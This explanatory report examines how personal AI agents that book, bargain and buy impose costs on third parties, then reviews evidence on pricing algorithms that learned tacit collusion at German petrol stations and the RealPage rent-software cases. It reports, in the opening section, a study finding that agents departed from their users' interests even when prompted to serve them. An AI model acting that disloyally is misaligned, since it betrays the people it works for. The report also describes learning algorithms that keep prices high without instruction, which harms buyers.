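# Externalities of personal AI agents that bargain, book and buy for people

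## What an externality is when software acts for a person

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person, such as searching, bargaining, booking or paying. Most such agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An externality is a cost or benefit to third parties that the decision-maker does not take into account. Economists use the idea to explain why factories pollute and roads clog. It applies directly to personal agents, because a restaurant booking made for one person can leave another, who had no say in it, without a table.

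### From instruction to payment

LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, describes how an agent might buy an insurance policy. The agent asks the user what cover she needs and what her budget is, collects her insurance history, compares policies, negotiates with insurers and buys one. To do this well, it needs to know a lot about her. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a paper on whether such agents stay loyal, notes that users already connect their inboxes, calendars, financial accounts and purchase histories, and that they delegate decisions as important as choosing insurance.

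Agents pay in one of two ways, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of live figures from a company that screens online orders for fraud. Some fill the cart and type in the card details on the shop's ordinary web pages, as a customer would. Others use a commerce protocol, through which the shop gives the agent access to its checkout. The user may approve each purchase at the end or only set a limit beforehand. OpenAI's Wallet, which Wahba (2026) describes in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, allows users to set a limit instead of approving each purchase.

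An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. The counterparty is the shop, restaurant or private seller on the other side of the deal. A third party is anyone affected by the agent's action who neither gave the instruction nor agreed to the deal.

It is not always obvious who the principal is. LaMontagne reports that researchers at MIT distinguish between an agent that a platform lends to its customers and one that the customer owns and takes from shop to shop. The platform has an incentive to make its own agent favour its own products. *Et Tu, Brute?* tested agents that read a user's inbox and profile and then ranked choices from a pool of 200, and found that they could depart from the user's interest even when prompted to serve it. Such disloyalty harms the principal, but fixing it would not help third parties, because a perfectly loyal agent will still hold five tables if that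 serves its user.

### Real losses and transfers

The standard example of an externality is pollution. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a legal study, uses the example of a firm that makes and sells aluminium. The price covers what the firm pays for, such as metal and labour, but not the damage that the pollution does to other people. Buyer and seller therefore ignore that damage and trade more than they would if they had to pay for it. Externalities can also be positive.

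Now suppose that an agent holds five restaurant tables for one dinner, so that its user can decide on the night, and cancels four of them too late for anyone to refill. The user gains flexibility worth £5. Four other diners, who would have taken those tables, each lose an evening worth £40. The user is £5 better off, the others are £160 worse off, and £155 of value has disappeared. (The restaurants lose takings as well, but they are counterparties: they accepted the bookings and could have asked for a deposit.)

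A second case looks similar but is what economists call a pecuniary externality, an effect on third parties that works only through prices, so that one side's loss is another's gain. Suppose a used bicycle is about to sell for £50 when an agent bids on it for its user. The bid fails but pushes the price up to £60, so the buyer pays £10 more and the seller receives £10 more.

What a rule should do, if anything, depends on this distinction. A rule that stopped the extra table bookings would leave people better off in total, whereas one that stopped the extra bid would save the buyer £10 at the seller's expense and make a bicycle less likely to go to whoever wants it most. Pecuniary effects can still do harm. The £10 may matter a great deal to a buyer who has little money, and high prices can cause real losses by driving buyers away. If a bicycle costs a shop £50 to supply and the shop charges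 £80, a customer who would have paid £70 goes without, and £20 of benefit is lost without anyone else gaining it.

Collusion produces losses of this sort. Sellers collude when they keep prices above what they would charge if they competed. They may agree to do this, as in a cartel, or only react to one another, which is called tacit collusion. Software can also keep prices above competitive levels without being told to collude. Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite German petrol stations as real-world evidence in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of the field for economists.

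Two other kinds of harm do not depend on prices. Congestion occurs when each extra user of a limited service makes it slower or scarcer for the rest, as on a motorway or a booking line. Depletion occurs when people take too much from a common-pool resource, which is a stock that many can draw on and that can run out, such as a fishery. Unlike a traffic jam, which clears when the drivers go home, an overfished stock may not recover.

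### Four kinds of remedy

A corrective fee is a charge equal to the cost that an action imposes on others. In the restaurant case it would be £40 for every table released too late. The user would then have to pay £160 for £5 of flexibility, and so would book only one table. A fee has the advantage of allowing exceptions, since someone who valued a spare table at £60 could still hold it and pay. But setting the fee requires knowing that each late release costs others £40.

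A limit, such as one booking per person per evening, needs no such figure, but it does need a way to tell that five bookings come from one person. It also stops the £60 case along with the £5 one. Such rules generally have to be mandatory, as *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* points out. Two parties who both gain from a deal would set aside an optional rule that protects an outsider.

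Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, and the prospect of paying encourages care. For this to work, the injured person must know that an agent acted and whose it was, but a diner who finds every restaurant full on Saturday does not suspect an agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but seldom found any notice to the people affected or any way for them to challenge the act. Hadfield and Koh add that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could not foresee or control.

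Liability also raises the question of who is best placed to prevent the harm, and often that will be the agent's developer. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a theoretical paper on automated access to online accounts, writes the cost to platforms and third parties (from fraud, leaks of private data, security weaknesses and the load on computer systems) as

K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i)

where i is the investment on the agent's side, ρ₀ is the cost when that investment is zero, and ρ₁ measures how effective the investment is at reducing risk. If ρ₁ equals 1, the first unit of investment halves the cost, and it takes three units to bring it down to a quarter. The shape of the curve is an assumption and nobody has measured it. It does make the incentive plain, though: a developer who pays for all of i and bears little of K will stop investing too early.

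The last remedy is bargaining among those affected. The four diners together would pay up to £160 for the tables, and the user would give them up for anything above £5, so there is plenty of room for a deal. But the diners do not know one another or who holds the tables, and finding out would take more than an evening. Economists call such obstacles transaction costs. The MIT researchers whose work LaMontagne reports expect agents to reduce them dramatically. If they are right, a diner's agent might one day find the user's agent and buy a table for £10. But such a market would also reward people for holding tables they never meant to use. Ticket touts already work this way, and easier bargaining would help them as much as it would help the diners.

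### Why delegation changes the scale

None of these problems is new. People double-booked restaurants by telephone, and mainly the effort of calling kept them from doing it more. If each call takes £2 worth of somebody's time, four extra calls cost £8, and nobody spends £8 to gain £5. An agent makes the same bookings with almost no effort from the user. LaMontagne's article presents this as a benefit, and for the user it is one, since tasks such as finding contractors or negotiating a lease become worth doing. But the effort also protected strangers by discouraging extra bookings, although nobody designed it to. A booking system that relied on that effort now needs another way to discourage them.

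Many agents also run on copies of the same model, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh explain when such mistakes affect other people. No user can spell out every preference, so an agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing. If each shopper is a small part of the market, and the errors are independent and average out to zero, prices don't change and only the user is worse off. If the errors lean the same way, perhaps because the agents share a bias towards certain marketplaces or an outsider has manipulated them, prices move for everybody and stop reflecting what people want. As a precedent, Hadfield and Koh cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when about $1 trillion of market value vanished within 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the fall worse. Shopping is slower than financial trading, but a popular restaurant could face the same bunching of orders at eight o'clock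 on a Saturday.

The user's instruction can also leave out costs to others. "Get me a good table on Saturday" doesn't mention other diners. A human assistant given the same instruction would probably still hesitate to book tables at five restaurants, because people fill the gaps in an instruction with shared norms about decent behaviour. Hadfield and Koh compare this problem to that of contracts, which can never cover every contingency, and say that how to build agents that fill the gaps as people do is an open question. Until it is answered, an agent will tend to pursue whatever the instruction rewards, and will consider the costs to others only if the user, the developer or a rule makes it do so.

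### What economists expect and do not know

Hadfield and Koh do not predict that agents will make third parties worse off on balance. Agents can search with little effort and have more information about what is on sale, which should increase competition between shops and lower prices even for people who use no agent. They also cite a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' departures from their users' wishes change demand in a way that lowers prices, and consumers gain even after subtracting the losses from these mistakes. The lower prices would be a positive pecuniary externality.

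The survey also reports less favorable results. In a model by Annie Liang, software copies of people search for partners among an unlimited population of other copies. When many traits matter, even small errors in the copies make the search so unreliable that a person does better by meeting just two others face to face. In bargaining, a negotiator who is less eager to settle gets better terms, and a user can set an agent's eagerness more freely than a human negotiator's. If both sides choose agents that hold out for better terms, they may miss deals that would have helped both.

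The survey leaves open whether many agents searching at once would create enough congestion to cancel the gain from easier search, which is the most important question for bookings and queues. It also identifies a shortage of tests of how agents behave in groups. The test scores it quotes for single models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have surpassed them. The theoretical points are less dated because they depend on copying, easy search and incomplete instructions, which more capable models do not eliminate.

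### How much buying agents did by late 2026

AI agents make a very small share of all purchases. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that agents placed about one order in 6,150 on Black Friday 2026, the big American sales day. As that title indicates, far more people used AI to choose what to buy than to buy it.

However, Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders between 26 and 30 November as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Muse, which Meta introduced only in September, placed 53% of agent orders in the week to 29 November. These are one vendor's figures from its own network of shops. If they can be combined with Manic's, a second year of growth at that pace would bring agents to about 3% of orders, though growth from almost nothing seldom continues at the same rate.

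Traffic figures are harder to interpret. Angelo (2026) reports in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* that the security company Cheq recorded a hundredfold surge in visits by agents, while Wahba cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that put AI assistants at under 1% of retailers' web traffic. Neither figure shows how much agents bought, because retailers cannot yet connect agents' visits to sales, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026). Some shops, including Amazon, also block outside agents altogether.

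Shoppers had reasons not to let AI buy for them. Wahba reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. When the payments company Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) covers a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, up from 49% a year earlier. The survey measured intentions, and the bank has no data on whether people used AI less.

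Because there are so few purchases by personal agents to observe, evidence on how these agents affect third parties comes from several kinds of indirect source. A single incident proves that a harm can happen, but not how often. Simulations, in which language models trade with one another in an artificial market, are easy to repeat and good at isolating a cause, but the harm may depend on the market rules the researcher wrote. Experiments with people involve real preferences, though usually with small stakes and over a short time. Field studies follow real markets over years and deserve the most weight on whether a harm occurs outside the laboratory, but the software they study mostly works for firms.

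## Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations

Firms, not drivers, use the software that sets prices at petrol stations. It is relevant to personal agents because it provides the best field evidence that algorithms with separate owners can raise prices. Someone whose agent sells a bicycle or rents out a spare room also puts an automated seller into a market alongside other people's.

The evidence comes from simulations and a field study of German petrol stations. The simulations show how high prices could arise without any agreement between sellers, and the field study found that margins rose after stations began using pricing software. Economists still dispute how far the simulations explain the rise in Germany.

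### When undercutting does not pay

In a hypothetical example, two petrol stations on the same road each earn 50 a day while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it takes most of the customers and earns 80 that day. The other then cuts its price too, starting a price war, and from then on each earns 20 a day.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the owner cares about later profits. Let δ (delta) be the weight of tomorrow's profit relative to today's, so that at δ = 0.9 a euro tomorrow counts as 90 cents and a euro the day after as 81. Keeping the price high is then worth

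50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth

80 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 80 + 20δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that the high price is worth at least as much when 50 ≥ 80 − 60δ, that is, when δ is 0.5 or more. The undercutter gains 30 once and loses 30 on every later day, and at δ = 0.5 those losses are worth exactly 30 today. With other profits the threshold is

(undercutting profit − high-price profit) / (undercutting profit − price-war profit).

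*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same set-up, in which one price cut ends the high prices for ever, but lets the two sellers differ in patience. High prices last only if both sellers are patient enough, so one impatient seller is enough to start a price war.

The threshold also depends on how quickly the rival reacts. If the rival takes two days, the undercutter earns 80 twice and the threshold rises to 0.71. If the rival takes half a day, the threshold falls to 0.25. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, expect software to make collusion easier because it detects a price cut and responds before the undercutter has gained much.

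The owners can make this calculation without talking to each other. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so it seldom applies to tacit collusion. Regulators have tolerated tacit collusion partly because people find it hard to do. In early laboratory experiments it was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four.

### How Q-learning sets a price

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple software could collude on prices. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method that computer scientists developed for problems with a single decision-maker.

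A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table of profit estimates. Each row stands for a situation, which in these simulations is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period, and each column stands for a price the algorithm could charge now. Each entry is the algorithm's current estimate of the total profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries.

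In every period the algorithm finds the row for the last pair of prices and usually charges the price with the highest entry. Now and then it picks a price at random, because it can't learn what a price earns without trying it. It then collects its profit, sees what the rival charged, and corrects the one entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the next row)

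Here α (alpha) is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future profit. Calvano and colleagues set them at 0.15 and 0.95 in their main experiment. Suppose the old entry is 800, the profit is 50 and the highest entry in the next row is 1,000, which is the total value of earning 50 in every period when δ = 0.95. The new entry is 0.85 × 800 + 0.15 × (50 + 0.95 × 1,000) = 830, which is 15% of the way from the old entry to the value of 1,000 implied by the algorithm's latest experience.

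At the start, the algorithm chooses every price at random. The share of prices chosen at random then falls by a fixed formula, to about 67% after 100,000 periods and under 2% after a million. The programmers did not instruct the algorithm to cooperate or give it a theory of how its rival behaves. The rival's price matters only because it helps determine which row of its table the algorithm uses.

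### High prices in the simulations

The simulated market had two firms selling similar products that cost 1 to make. A lower price attracted some of the rival's customers but not all of them, and some buyers bought nothing. Firms that competed would charge about 1.47, while a single owner of both would charge about 1.93. To measure where the algorithms ended up, Calvano and colleagues calculated

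Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. If competition yielded 20 and monopoly 50, a Δ of 0.85 would mean a profit of 45.5.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the algorithm. Average Δ was between 70% and 90% in every setting, and 85% in the main experiment. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, so adding sellers did less to restore competition than it had in the early experiments with people. When one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, Δ fell only to 71%. A competitor that entered and left at random reduced collusion most, but profits still stayed well above the competitive level.

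High prices alone don't prove collusion, since algorithms that learn badly might set them by mistake. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether prices fell when collusion could not be sustained. With a discount factor δ of 0.35, below the threshold of about 0.4 that the repeated-game condition gives for this market, the profit gain Δ dropped to 16%, and up to 12 points of that could come from rounding prices to the grid. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot respond to a price cut, also earned little extra profit.

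In their best-known test, Calvano and colleagues waited until the algorithms had finished learning, forced one to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both price as they had learned. From a starting price of 1.78, the rival cut its own price by about 13% in the next period, whatever the size of the first cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the undercutter's discounted profits in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts with a short price war, rather than the permanent one in the example above.

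### Margins after the software arrived

Germany is a good place to look for the same thing in a real market. Since 2013, its petrol stations have had to report every price change immediately to a public office, which passes the prices on to apps and navigation systems. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these price records to study what happened after the software became available.

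No public list shows which stations bought the software, so Clark, Ershov and their co-authors inferred it from the stations' behaviour. They tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to the price of crude oil and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

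Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a good manager might both buy the software and earn higher margins for other reasons. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's head office can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, and its decision is unlikely to depend on who manages a particular one. Economists call such a measure an instrument.

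On this basis, adoption raised margins (the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price) by about 15% on average. In the journal version, margins rose only at stations that had competitors. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40%. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations with no rivals should have profited too, as should lone adopters whose rivals still set prices by hand.

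The size of the effect is less certain than its pattern. For markets where all stations adopted, Assad and her co-authors reported increases of 28% in their 2020 working paper and 38% in 2021. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30% in its description of a 2024 webinar by Ershov. The definition of an adopter also changed between versions. An increase of roughly 30–40% is a fair reading, similar to what earlier research found when petrol stations coordinated their prices.

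In the January 2021 working paper of the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. Better use of data should have raised margins sooner, so the delay suggests that the algorithms had to learn how to respond to each other. After both stations had adopted, a station also became more likely to cut its price immediately after its rival did, but no more likely to follow a rise.

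In the 2021 version, the estimated cost to drivers in two-station markets is about 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. Some of these drivers are strictly third parties. When one station already has the software and the station across the road buys it, prices rise at both, so the first station's customers pay more because of a decision by a business they don't use. Most of that money is a transfer from drivers to stations, and the net loss comes from the journeys that people no longer make.

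### Did German stations really use the software?

A sharp change in pricing can have other causes, such as a new manager, so the list of adopters must contain errors. Random errors would usually hide an effect rather than create one. It would be more serious if something other than the software changed pricing in the summer of 2017 and also raised margins. But that cause would have to raise margins only where every competitor changed its pricing, which is hard to explain without the software.

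Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, directly observed which algorithm each Swedish station used between 2021 and 2023. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were on average somewhat lower with it, though they charged relatively more in the afternoon, when demand peaks. This is evidence against the idea that such software always raises prices. It doesn't contradict the German result, which appeared only where all local competitors had adopted the software, because a handful of stations provides little evidence about such places. Friberg also found that in two-station markets algorithms, most of which followed fixed rules instead of learning, responded to price cuts faster than people did.

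The German data also don't show whose software each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that one vendor, a2i Systems, had many customers in Germany. Some separately owned stations may therefore have used the same company's software, which is a different problem that the next section discusses for rent software. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software for this reason. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the brands or vendors.

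Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites work on markets other than petrol. Musolff found that repricing on Amazon was consistent with tacit collusion. In work by Brown and MacKay, prices rose for all sellers when only some had faster pricing technology, whereas a single adopter made no difference in the German petrol market.

People may also override the software's prices. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, a 2025 laboratory experiment, participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Some overrode it and others undercut their rivals' algorithms, which discouraged further adoption. The experiment produced only limited evidence of more collusion. German vendors, by contrast, claim that a large majority of their customers let the software run without intervention.

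### Could the algorithms have learned in time?

In one typical setting, the simulated algorithms needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would take about eight years if they set a price every five minutes. A German station that changed its price ten times a day would make only 3,650 changes in the year before margins rose.

Calvano and colleagues raised this problem themselves and gave several answers. Profits began to rise long before the algorithms settled, and a firm can train its software in advance. When they matched an algorithm trained against one rival with a different rival, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. More advanced methods learn faster because they correct many entries at once.

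These answers make collusion within a year plausible, but they also make the simulations less comparable to the German stations. Vendors say their software starts from historical prices, sales and costs, so unlike the simulated sellers, the German stations almost certainly did not learn from scratch. Nobody outside the vendors knows exactly how they learned.

The simulated sellers also changed their prices at the same moment, which is unrealistic. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) found less collusion when simulated sellers changed prices at random times. When the algorithms knew only a rival's average price since their own last change, they colluded only if their changes mostly coincided. When they could see the rival's current price, they colluded under almost any timing. The German system publishes current prices, so random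 timing probably does little to protect drivers there.

Publishing prices can still help buyers. Conjeaud and colleagues cite evidence that the German system increased competition. In Western Australia, where stations must also change their prices simultaneously once a day, most academic studies point to higher prices and tacit collusion.

### High prices without real punishment

Abada and Lambin (2023) made a deeper objection, which Conjeaud and colleagues summarise: outcomes that look collusive may result from too little exploration. An algorithm might try a low price early on, while its rival is also charging little, and earn almost nothing. Its profit estimate for that price will then be low. If the algorithm stops experimenting, the estimate may never be corrected, even if the same price would now take most of the rival's customers. Both sellers can therefore keep their prices high without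 any threat, because neither algorithm has retested the lower price.

Other work supports this. In a simulation by Asker and co-authors, short-sighted algorithms ended up charging competitive prices when they also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes the exploration phase as a kind of costless game played before the real one. A firm that experimented with random prices in a live market would lose money on every mistake.

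In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) weaken the main reply to this objection, the test with the forced price cut. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market and reproduced both the high prices and the reaction to a cut. Then they switched learning off and forced one seller to raise its price. In 960 of the pairs, the rival lowered its price much as it had after a cut. A seller that wants to deter undercutting has little reason to react this way to a rise. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same place from every possible starting combination, so the recovery after a cut would have followed any disturbance.

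Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable way to depart from the high prices, given exactly how the rival would react. The single-period cut that Calvano and colleagues used lost money in 92% of pairs, as before, but the best departure raised profits by 17.5% on average. This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that in about half of sessions neither algorithm could do better along the path it was on. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that finding, but trained their main group differently, for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts. At the least, their result means that a high price in such a simulation can last because neither algorithm has tried a profitable way to undercut it.

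High prices can arise in even simpler ways. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) analyses sellers that estimate demand from their own past prices and ignore their rivals. If a seller's prices happen to move with its rivals' prices, it loses few customers when it charges more, concludes that buyers don't mind higher prices, and raises its price again. The paper shows that prices can come to move together even when each seller experiments independently.

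A driver pays the same whether a threat or a mistake keeps the price up, but the cause affects how long the price will last and what could bring it down. If the cause is a mistake, a cleverer competitor can profit by undercutting. Mixing sellers that use different kinds of algorithm may also help. When Keppo and colleagues set a language-model seller against a Q-learning one, prices stayed within 8% of the competitive level. The German evidence fits a threat somewhat better than the simulations do, because stations there became quicker to match price cuts but not price rises. However, a simple price-matching rule would produce the same pattern.

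### Rewarding price cuts and auditing sellers

One remedy makes undercutting more profitable. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules under which an online marketplace steers buyers towards sellers that cut their prices, for instance by showing them more prominently. In the repeated-game condition, if the extra customers raise the undercutter's profit from 80 to 110, the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the undercutter also keeps a better position afterwards and earns 35 a day instead of 20, the threshold rises to 0.8.

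A patient seller's decision to cut its price depends mostly on what it would earn afterwards. At the δ of 0.95 in the simulations, a seller that earned 110 on the first day of a cut would still need about 47 a day afterwards to make the cut worthwhile, almost as much as it earned from high prices. A brief boost in the search results would therefore do little to encourage price cuts, and the marketplace would have to keep track of who cut first and keep favouring that seller. Buyers might then miss a product they would have liked better. Petrol stations have no marketplace that controls what drivers see, although the apps that list German prices could put recent price-cutters at the top.

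Competition authorities could also examine the algorithms. Calvano and colleagues suggest that they demand a copy and test it in a simulated market, and Clark and Ershov propose flagging software that reacts to price cuts in order to keep prices high. Such tests could miss an algorithm that overcharges when it faces its usual rival. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms that had trained separately, with learning off, the markup over the competitive price fell by 80%.

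Hartline and co-authors (2024, 2025) propose a statistical audit of the data that a seller's algorithm produces in its own market. The audit tests whether the seller could have earned more by charging a different price, given what its rivals actually charged. In the example of the two stations, a seller that keeps earning 50 a day when a lower price would have brought in 80 is passing up 30 that a seller making the most of current conditions would have taken. The regulator doesn't need to find evidence of an agreement, understand the code, or know whether a threat or poor learning kept the price up.

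The auditor needs to know the seller's costs. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes simulations in which Q-learning sellers passed the audit because their high prices looked like competitive prices for a firm with higher costs. A petrol station's costs are easier to estimate than most because wholesale prices are observable and make up much of what the station pays for a litre. An auditor would find it much harder to estimate what a used bicycle or a spare room costs the person whose agent is offering it.

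## Rent-setting software shared by competing landlords

In American rental housing, unlike at the German petrol stations, there is clear evidence that competitors shared a software vendor. RealPage, a Texas company, supplied rent-setting software to landlords who competed for tenants in the same cities. Renters began suing over it in 2022, and the US government followed in 2024. The software was a common agent, meaning it acted for several competitors at once. A personal agent could become one too if a single AI company's model priced spare rooms or used bicycles for thousands of rival sellers.

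### From landlords' records to a recommended rent

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the government's settlement with RealPage, describes three products. AI Revenue Management and YieldStar drew confidential data directly from the programs landlords use to record applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy. The third, Lease Rent Options, used data that landlords typed in, which sometimes included confidential figures.

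RealPage used the data to train its models and to run them. One model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat in a particular building, and two others predicted how likely an existing tenant was to renew. When a landlord ran the software, it combined these predictions with other data to estimate supply and demand at the building, then recommended a rent for each floor plan and a price for each flat. It also used rivals' figures at this stage, some of which RealPage and landlords had collected by telephone and email. Newsday reported that landlords received new recommendations daily and did not have to follow them.

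A landlord can learn things from confidential data that advertisements don't show. For example, a rival might let a flat for $1,600 after advertising it at $1,700, or have so few empty flats that it has no reason to discount. This information could push rents up or down. But the Justice Department alleged that RealPage had added "guardrails", rules that overrode the model and tended to push rents up. It also alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings for users of the software.

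### Why a common adviser can raise rents

Suppose that two buildings face each other, and that each can let

q = 180 − 0.1p + 0.02r

flats when it charges a monthly rent of p and the other charges r. If one building raises its rent by $100, it loses 10 tenants. Two of them move across the road and eight leave the neighbourhood. To keep the sums simple, letting a flat costs the landlord nothing.

If each landlord maximises its own revenue, both charge 180 / (0.2 − 0.02) = $1,000 a month and let 100 flats. An adviser maximising their combined revenue would recommend 180 / (0.2 − 0.04) = $1,125, because tenants who move from one building to the other still pay rent to one of its clients. Each building would then let 90 flats and take in $101,250 a month instead of $100,000. The remaining tenants would pay $125 more, and 20 flats would stand empty even though households would have paid at least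 $1,000 for each.

This can happen without the landlords speaking to each other, but only if they follow the advice. If just one landlord went back to $1,000, it would take in $102,500. Trust in the software, the trouble of overriding it, or fear of the price war described in the previous section might prevent that. A landlord without the software would also gain from the higher rents. If its neighbour charged $1,125, its most profitable rent would be $1,012.50, so its tenants would pay more because of software that neither they nor their landlord had chosen.

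### Estimates of the effect on rents

RealPage says that its software is used for fewer than 10% of rental units and that a housing shortage drives high rents, the Associated Press reported. The low national share is weak evidence about a neighbourhood where several large buildings use the software. The shortage argument is harder to dismiss, because software that only predicted demand well would also raise rents when housing was short.

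Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to determine whether pricing software helps landlords respond to the market or coordinate rents. They matched records of which management companies had adopted the software with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more than others in booms and lowered them more in busts, as RealPage's defence would predict. But where more buildings used it, rents were higher even in buildings that did not. They then estimated how tenants choose between buildings, and tested whether rents were closer to what landlords would charge to maximise their own profits or their joint profits with other users of the same software. Joint pricing fitted better, and it added about $25 a month to the average rent.

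*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2024) estimates the cost of landlords coordinating through the software at $70 a month for each flat priced with it, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Both figures hold only if the landlords were in fact coordinating.

Both estimates combine field data with a model of how landlords compete, and neither comes from an experiment. Landlords may have adopted the software first in cities where demand was about to grow, which would make it look more harmful than it was. The range of $25 to $70 is therefore less certain than the finding that the software made rents more responsive to demand. But the defence that the software only tracked demand does not explain why joint pricing fitted the data better.

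### The settlements with RealPage and the landlords

The government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024, and the government added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. It claimed that sharing confidential data and using software designed to align rents were each unlawful agreements under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

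RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. The settlement needed a judge's approval, but RealPage had to follow its terms in the meantime. When the software recommends a rent, it may now use only the landlord's own confidential data and public information, with narrow exceptions. Confidential data used for training must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in force. RealPage's existing models may not use such data to distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and future models may not use it to distinguish between any areas within the country.

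Under the other terms, any guardrails on rent changes must treat increases and decreases alike, and RealPage may not obstruct a landlord who wants to override a recommendation. It must also stop surveying landlords for confidential figures, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years.

These terms remove the most direct way for one landlord's current data to affect a rival's rent, but competitors may still use the same model. RealPage told clients to expect only "limited product adjustments", according to Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*.

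Rico (2025) reported that Greystar, the largest American landlord, and 25 other companies would pay renters more than $141 million. A second group of landlords agreed in May 2026 to pay $218 million, including $56 million from Equity Residential, according to Multifamily Dive. The landlords denied wrongdoing but promised to stop supplying confidential data for rent recommendations. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court has approved the settlements.

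The total is less than a tenth of what the Council estimated renters lost in 2023 alone, although the settling landlords own or manage only some of the buildings. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official claims website, accepts claims from people who rented in buildings licensed for the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The deadline is 29 January 2027. The site does not list RealPage among the settling defendants.

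Under a July 2026 ruling, five attorneys general can still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages that the private settlements already cover, according to *IN RE*, Law360's timeline of the litigation. In the federal government's case, Greystar settled in August 2025. Willow Bridge, another large property manager, settled later, Law360 reports in *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*.

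### Why the Las Vegas hotels won

Hotel guests in Las Vegas brought a similar case against several casino hotels and Cendyn, whose program GuestRev recommended room prices to all the hotels. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claim in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* describes this as the first appellate decision on algorithmic pricing software.

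The main difference was that the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. Each hotel gave Cendyn its own confidential prices and occupancy figures, but the software took competitors' prices from public sources. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm with several hotels as clients. Such a firm's clients all learn what guests want, but each still gains by winning guests from the others. The judges added that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential information among its customers.

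The guests had also dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another to use the software and follow its advice. The hotels had adopted it at different times over about a decade, starting in 2004. Without that claim, the guests could challenge only the hotels' separate software licences, and the court held that these did not restrain competition for hotel rooms.

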